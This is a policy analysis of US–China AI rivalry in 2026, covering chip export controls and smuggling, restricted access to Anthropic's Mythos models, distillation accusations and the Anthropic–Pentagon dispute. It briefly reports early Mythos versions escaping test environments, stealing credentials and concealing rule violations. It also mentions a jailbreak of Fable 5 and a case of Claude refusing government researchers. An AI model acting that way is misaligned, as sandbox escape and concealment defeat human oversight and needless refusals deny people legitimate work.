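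Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with reduced processing power but fast memory. The H200 has over six times as much processing power. McGuire warned about what the new policy allowed, calculating that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales started far more slowly.

On November 16, 2026, the administration tightened the controls again. Until then, Chinese companies generally could not own restricted chips anywhere, but they could rent them from foreign data centers. The new rule requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows the center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's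 total is roughly its trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so 750 H100s reach the limit.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the limit as about 330 chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750. The figures are compatible because VOA refers to more advanced chips. Both are far below the tens of thousands of chips used in a frontier training run. The rule counts linked data centers together, so a developer can't easily avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites.

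The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies there are exempt if they report their purchases each month. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license. Officials will decide case by case and have not said what standards they will apply, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule could therefore turn out to be close to a ban or fairly permissive.

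### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. It adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to nearly 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It then combines the result with a separate estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch's assumptions run from about 10% to 80%.

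The central estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which would have raised China's share of world compute from about 6% to about 9%. Trade records also suggest large hidden shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in corresponding exports.

The largest prosecution concerns servers from a company widely believed to be Super Micro Computer of California. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent many of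 them to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Prosecutors say Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking servers to fool a government inspector. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they then moved onto the dummy servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

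The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty on October 9 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. His plea establishes that a conspiracy existed, but not that the other two men, Liaw and Chang, joined it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was still a fugitive in October. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which cut ties with all three. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says the servers went to Alibaba through a Thai company, but Alibaba denies receiving any banned chips.

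### Subsidiaries, rented chips and Kimi K3

A Chinese company can also try to use restricted chips outside China, for example by buying them through a foreign subsidiary. American rules require a license to sell the chips to any subsidiary with a Chinese parent, wherever it is, so this works only if the owner stays hidden or the seller misreads the rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Trump officials spent months examining such sales, and that a government memo in May 2026 restated that the ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips covered them.

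Renting compute overseas was simpler than smuggling chips because it was usually legal before November. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that Chinese companies would get nearly a third of their advanced compute from overseas rentals by the end of 2027 and 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If that forecast is right, the November rule targets a source of compute more than four times as large as smuggling.

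The accusations against Moonshot AI involve both rented and owned chips. On July 22, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. He also said it had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models," as quoted in AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation as well, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions.

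Owning the servers without a license would have broken American rules, but using someone else's chips in Thailand might not have, since such rentals were generally permitted in July. The word "likely" also leaves open whether the chips in Thailand were used to train Kimi K3. Kratsios's statement is an official accusation that no court has tested. The Chinese embassy called the comments "entirely unfounded," and Moonshot did not respond to reporters.

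### Nvidia's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed companies far down the supply chain, "our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken export laws or knowingly diverted chips.

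Many of the senators' questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to the press reports that Epoch used. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China, though Epoch's estimate includes the possibility that none did. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

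Huang's credibility suffered because he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he did not believe she was a spy. Lawmakers also said that Nvidia's general counsel had contradicted him in a closed session the day before, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). None of this proves that Nvidia broke the law. But Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has conceded that it does not know where all of its chips go, and Huang promised a new compliance chief and tracking software, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

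### How China has responded

China has exerted its strongest pressure by restricting mineral exports. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets inside motors, missiles and fighter jets. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, and foreign carmakers soon ran short. In October, shortly after the United States extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much broader rules. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and both governments suspended their October measures.

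The truce came to include an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing, The Business Times reports. The threat seems to have influenced American decisions. Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). US officials complained that China was sending magnets too slowly.

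The November chip rule put this bargain at risk. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, and the truce is due to expire in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China has also moved to control exports of its own AI. In October the government proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its export control list. Companies must register exports of these technologies in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

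Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the American chips that Washington does allow. In 2025 Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the H20 and another reduced-capability Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that Washington had licensed small amounts of its H200 chip for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether Beijing would allow the imports.

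Chinese developers still seemed to want Nvidia chips, which smugglers were selling at well above the list price. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get a better offer. That explanation is weaker now, because Beijing hesitated even after it was offered the H200, though it may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. If Beijing expects Washington to change the rules again, it also has good reason to keep Chinese companies from depending on American chips.

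### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of the controls point to Huawei, which in 2019 designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip. TSMC manufactured it, but the United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei did not make another AI chip until 2024, and that one was substantially worse relative to Nvidia's, McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He considers chipmaking the hardest industry for China to copy, because the machines China lacks are the most complicated ever built.

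In December 2025, McGuire expected Huawei to make about 400,000 AI chips that year and considered 800,000 a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000, though many contained foreign parts it had stockpiled. But McGuire also calculated that even on the aggressive assumption, Huawei would have only about 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, which is close to Epoch's estimate.

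Critics argue that the controls push China to become self-reliant. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost fourteenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, to $4.73 billion, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that the ban led Chinese developers to design more efficient models and to plan for chips other than Nvidia's. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that restrictions have not slowed China's progress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), though his company would profit from looser restrictions.

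IFP replies that Huawei has enough customers but can't make enough chips, because of the separate controls on chipmaking machines. IFP also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. China was already spending heavily on self-reliance before 2022, so only part of Huawei's growth can be due to the controls. Chip bans probably increase demand for Huawei's products, but equipment bans limit how many it can make, and so far the limit on supply has mattered more.

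Compute measurements support the claim that the controls have held China back, but they can't show by how much. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. Since 2022, China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because American companies began spending enormous sums on AI after ChatGPT appeared.

The evidence of an effect on AI models is weaker. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If China's stock grew at that rate, it would take about 20 months to reach the present American total, which is 7.2 times as large. Yet most broad comparisons up to the summer of 2026 put Chinese models only four to eight months behind. Distillation, published research, rented chips and efficient design could all help explain the difference. American compute is also spread over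 many uses, and most of it does not go to the leading AI developers. The large American lead in chips has therefore produced a much smaller lead in models, though it also lets American companies run more copies of their models.

The political damage is harder to measure. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls may upset Chinese leaders more than any issue except Taiwan. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong called the November rule part of a policy of "technological containment". Chinese officials already had reasons to suspect containment before the 2022 controls. But American supporters of the controls openly say the aim is to keep the largest possible lead, which makes it hard for Washington to persuade Beijing that the controls are only about weapons.

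The November rule should be a better test of what controls can do, because it closes a legal route that had eased China's shortage. Its 90-day grace period ends in mid-February 2027. If officials enforce it strictly and Chinese developers still keep pace, the case that chips decide the race will look much weaker.

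## Who may use the strongest models

Chip controls limit who can build frontier models. Since April 2026, American companies and officials have also limited who can use them. The main case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to sell to the public.

### How access widens

Developers usually release a new frontier model in stages. Their own staff use it first, to write code and run experiments. Government institutes and outside specialists then test it for dangerous abilities. Selected customers may get access next, under contracts that limit how they use it. The public version comes last, with safeguards such as smaller models that screen each request and block dangerous ones. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can withdraw access at any stage.

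Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent summary of its safety documents. Internal use carries its own risks, since early versions broke out of restricted test environments, stole login credentials and covered up violations of their rules, according to *Overview*, a companion summary.

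Government testing has become more formal. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The scheme is voluntary, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies may come to treat it as compulsory.

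The NSA also hacks foreign networks, so a rival could suspect that the agency will use the model during those 30 days as well as test it. The order calls for limits on how agencies use the models, but no foreign government can check whether the agencies comply.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to organizations that would use it for cyber defense, in a program called Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, abilities that would help criminals as much as the people who maintain the software. Anthropic attributed the decision to limit access to the model's "large increase in capabilities". According to *Overview*, the company's safety policy did not require the limit.

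Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners. Most are large American technology and security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system that runs much of the internet. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

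These partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 new participants in more than 15 countries. The company chose organizations whose software is widely relied on. In most cases, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, names India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and several European countries. It says NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

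| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's strongest models |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| April 7 | About 50 organizations, mostly American |
| June 2 | About 200 organizations |
| June 9 | The public, through Claude Fable 5; vetted partners, through Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | No customers, for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| By June 27 | More than 100 American organizations, for Mythos 5 |
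| July 1 | The public again, for Fable 5 |
| November | The public, through Fable 5.2; vetted organizations, through Mythos 5.2 |

Organizations outside the program worried about a model they could not test. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that German banks consulted the authorities and security experts about the risk. Some critics thought the restrictions were a marketing ploy, and BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* notes that Anthropic had filed to go public the day before it expanded the program.

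China was the most important country left out. At a meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic's staff to give Beijing access to the company's most advanced model, but the staff refused, according to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*. The request was unofficial, but American officials were practically certain that the Chinese government had approved it. Chinese officials argued that they needed such models to find flaws in their critical infrastructure. By August they feared that the United States would use Mythos as a weapon and were asking why Anthropic denied it to China for ordinary purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

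### How large the advance was

Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests, without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was much closer to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks too easy to separate the two. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI also found a step up from earlier models.

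The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 prominent organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also started spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Those advantages are useful because people still have to check the reports.

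### The June shutdown

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release this kind of model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called more effective than those of any previous model.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) suggests that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. According to the company, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws, and it found only minor problems that other public models could also find. The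 government published no detailed account of its own.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Trump's June 2 order, by its own terms, created no mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department acted under separate export powers. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the voluntary scheme and still abruptly lose its foreign customers.

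The department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions.

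### How other developers restrict access

OpenAI also limited who could use its GPT-5.5-Cyber. Third-party tests suggested that the model was as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In June the company restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

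Google keeps the weights of its main Gemini models secret, though it publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. None of the three American companies offers its leading models in mainland China, and Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere.

Chinese developers restrict access much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, while Alibaba has kept some of its strongest ones closed. This may change as the models improve. Chinese officials have discussed the risks with Alibaba and other companies, and in the summer of 2026 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed opening future models in tiers, based on how powerful and dangerous they are.

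The American system has become more routine since June. Security teams and biologists can apply for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did. Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model with safeguards added, so anyone who found a general way around those safeguards would have most of the capabilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users. At the end of November, the company paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

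### What restriction does to the rivalry

Restricting a model gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. The benefit of that time depends on how quickly defenders can check and repair flaws, which now takes longer than finding them. A team that learns of 300 flaws and can fix ten a week needs about seven months.

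Chinese companies get some of the benefit too, because they use Linux and other software that Glasswing partners have repaired and can install the same updates. The partners do not check software used only in China. Each update also lets an attacker compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger than before.

Beijing's fear of Mythos has some basis. Former US officials cited in La Nación said Washington hoped to keep China short of advanced chips while American intelligence agencies used the model to enter sensitive Chinese networks. Anthropic's refusal was also reasonable, because China could have used the model to attack American networks. Each side could describe its own position as defensive, as in the security dilemma.

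Secrecy adds to the problem by making it harder to tell how capable the best models are. In April, a projection of hacking skills from earlier public models would have been about seven months behind Mythos Preview. American officials were also unsure how far ahead their country was. According to La Nación, they had long put the lead at about six months, but some now thought it was nine months to a year. A rival that can't test the best model may assume the worst and speed up its own program, or try to steal the weights. White House officials took the request in Singapore as a sign that Beijing would try every way of getting Mythos.

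### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can distill a stronger model without access to its weights by collecting its answers to many prompts and training a weaker model on them. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work or write practice problems for it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's outputs. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses and technical records, some of which matched the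 public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the records.

Distillation can't replace most of the work of building a model. If those 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, they totaled 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion, over 400 times as many. But post-training needs far fewer examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of several small models, including versions of Meta's Llama, by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its R1 model. A few million good answers from Claude could therefore save a competitor a lot of research.

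In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale, as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports. A House committee had just approved a bill that would list the companies responsible and allow sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who studies US–China competition in AI, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" of the practice.

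In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot credited the model's performance to changes in its architecture, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Fable 5 could have made only a limited contribution, because the public had access to it for only about three days in June and two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a developer can collect answers within days, but most of Kimi K3's training must have come earlier.

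On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of taking output from US AI models. Anthropic had already accused three of them, and the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

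China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-controlled Global Times, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. They also complain that the American agencies published no evidence.

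The evidence that Chinese developers have distilled American models is fairly strong, though much of it comes from American companies and agencies with an interest in the dispute. The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Anthropic also cites distillation to defend chip controls, arguing that Chinese progress depends partly on copying and so does not prove that the controls have failed. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that Washington's plans will frighten Chinese developers.

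### Open-weight models

Open-weight models offer a simpler way around restrictions, because nobody can cut off a user who has already downloaded one. After the June shutdown, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers could now advertise reliability as well as low prices. By early September, Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 straight weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, though its figures exclude most of the business that American companies do directly with their customers.

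American companies use Chinese models too. In July the Republican chairs of two House committees questioned the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that such models can be capable, cheap and easy to customize. In a November report, they called the trend toward Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models.

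Running a Chinese model on an American server does not by itself send any data to China. A more plausible danger is a hidden weakness, such as a model that writes insecure code in certain situations. Nearly 200 American startups have urged the government not to cut off access to these models, arguing that losing it would make them less competitive.

Supporters of open models argue that they spread power more evenly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100 chips. A university or a small country could run it, adapt it to a local language and keep its data on its own machines. Beijing has used this argument in its diplomacy, offering technology and training to developing countries and helping to launch a 29-member cooperation group.

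Even when a model's weights are public, countries with more chips gain more from it. The best open-weight models also remain months behind the best closed ones. Publishing weights gives criminals the same access as everyone else, which is why American industry figures have urged China not to publish its most powerful models. Chinese developers could also stop publishing, leaving other countries with models that slowly become outdated.

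### Choices for other countries

Most countries can't build a frontier model, so they have to choose whom to depend on. Canada's cybersecurity agency got Mythos Preview in June, and ten days later Washington cut off all foreigners from its successor. Some European lawmakers called this power to cut off access a "kill switch". Britain's UK AISI is one of the best government testing institutes, but its access to models depends on the companies' cooperation. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to give the institute its latest model before release.

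Chinese open-weight models protect a country from suddenly losing access to American ones, but using Chinese models may cause trouble with Washington. Many governments will probably use American models for the hardest work and keep open-weight ones as a backup. That would be cheaper than building their own, but the backup would be weakest at tasks such as cyber defense, where being months behind matters most.

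The European Union wants more computing power of its own and plans to build seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centers, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence. The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

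The gigafactories would cost only a few percent of what the world spends on AI infrastructure each year. Epoch estimates that all countries outside the United States and China combined have about 18% of the world's AI compute, so a 15% share for Europe alone would be a huge increase. The new centers would also need mostly American-designed chips, which leaves Washington with some control over them.

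Countries could pool their efforts, and a draft of Canada's AI strategy reportedly proposed an alliance to do so. They already have some bargaining power. The Netherlands has the only maker of EUV machines, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Either country could threaten to restrict supplies if Washington cut off its access to models, but if it did restrict them, its companies would lose some of their best customers.

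## Large companies as powers in the rivalry

The United States depends on a few private companies for the AI that it hopes will keep it ahead of China. Their executives can turn down a military contract, take the government to court, or spend millions to defeat a member of Congress. The companies that helped make nuclear weapons had far less say over what happened to their products.

### What private ownership changes

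Private companies worked on the atomic bomb too. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plant and everything it produced, so DuPont couldn't sell plutonium to other customers or attach conditions to its use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all American bomb fuel. In the Soviet Union, the state ran the whole program, at first under Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria.

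The frontier AI companies own their models and sell them mostly to civilians, so they can refuse to sell to the US government. An arms maker such as Lockheed Martin can hardly do that, because it has few other possible buyers besides the allies Washington approves.

These companies were very large by late 2026. Anthropic went public on November 19 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Its share price on December 4 implied a value of about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal, though the company was still losing money. Nvidia had $115.8 billion in revenue and $65.3 billion in profit in a single quarter. Four such quarters would bring in about $463 billion in revenue, well above China's announced defense budget.

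Even companies this wealthy depend on governments for power plant permits, chip export licenses, and help against foreign spies. Some AI developers also depend on investment from other large companies. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, even though Google sells a competing model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, clashed over who decides how the military may use an AI model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and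 the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not check whether the department kept to these limits, because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

That fall, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a requirement for every AI contract.

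Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous to use or as too important to do without.

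Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it, even on civilian work. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million agreement, but a ban that reached its other customers was a much bigger threat. The company told the courts it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

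Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model after delivering it. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

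On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the second law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so the department could reasonably fear a refusal mid-operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that this law does not require one. The dissenting judge thought the law does require a hostile motive.

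The courts also weighed the evidence differently. The majority cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The two rulings are compatible on the main technical question. Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, but it can influence beforehand what the model will refuse to do. The department can test each version before using it, though no test covers every order that a war might require.

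Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. The government has still needed Anthropic's technology during the dispute, and by April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using the company's Mythos.

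### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. Google followed in April. The table compares Anthropic's position with OpenAI's published contract language and press reports of Google's contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
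| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Model may not direct weapons by itself where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance "not intended" |
| Company's technical control | None after delivery | Runs its own safeguards in the cloud | Adjusts its filters at the government's request |

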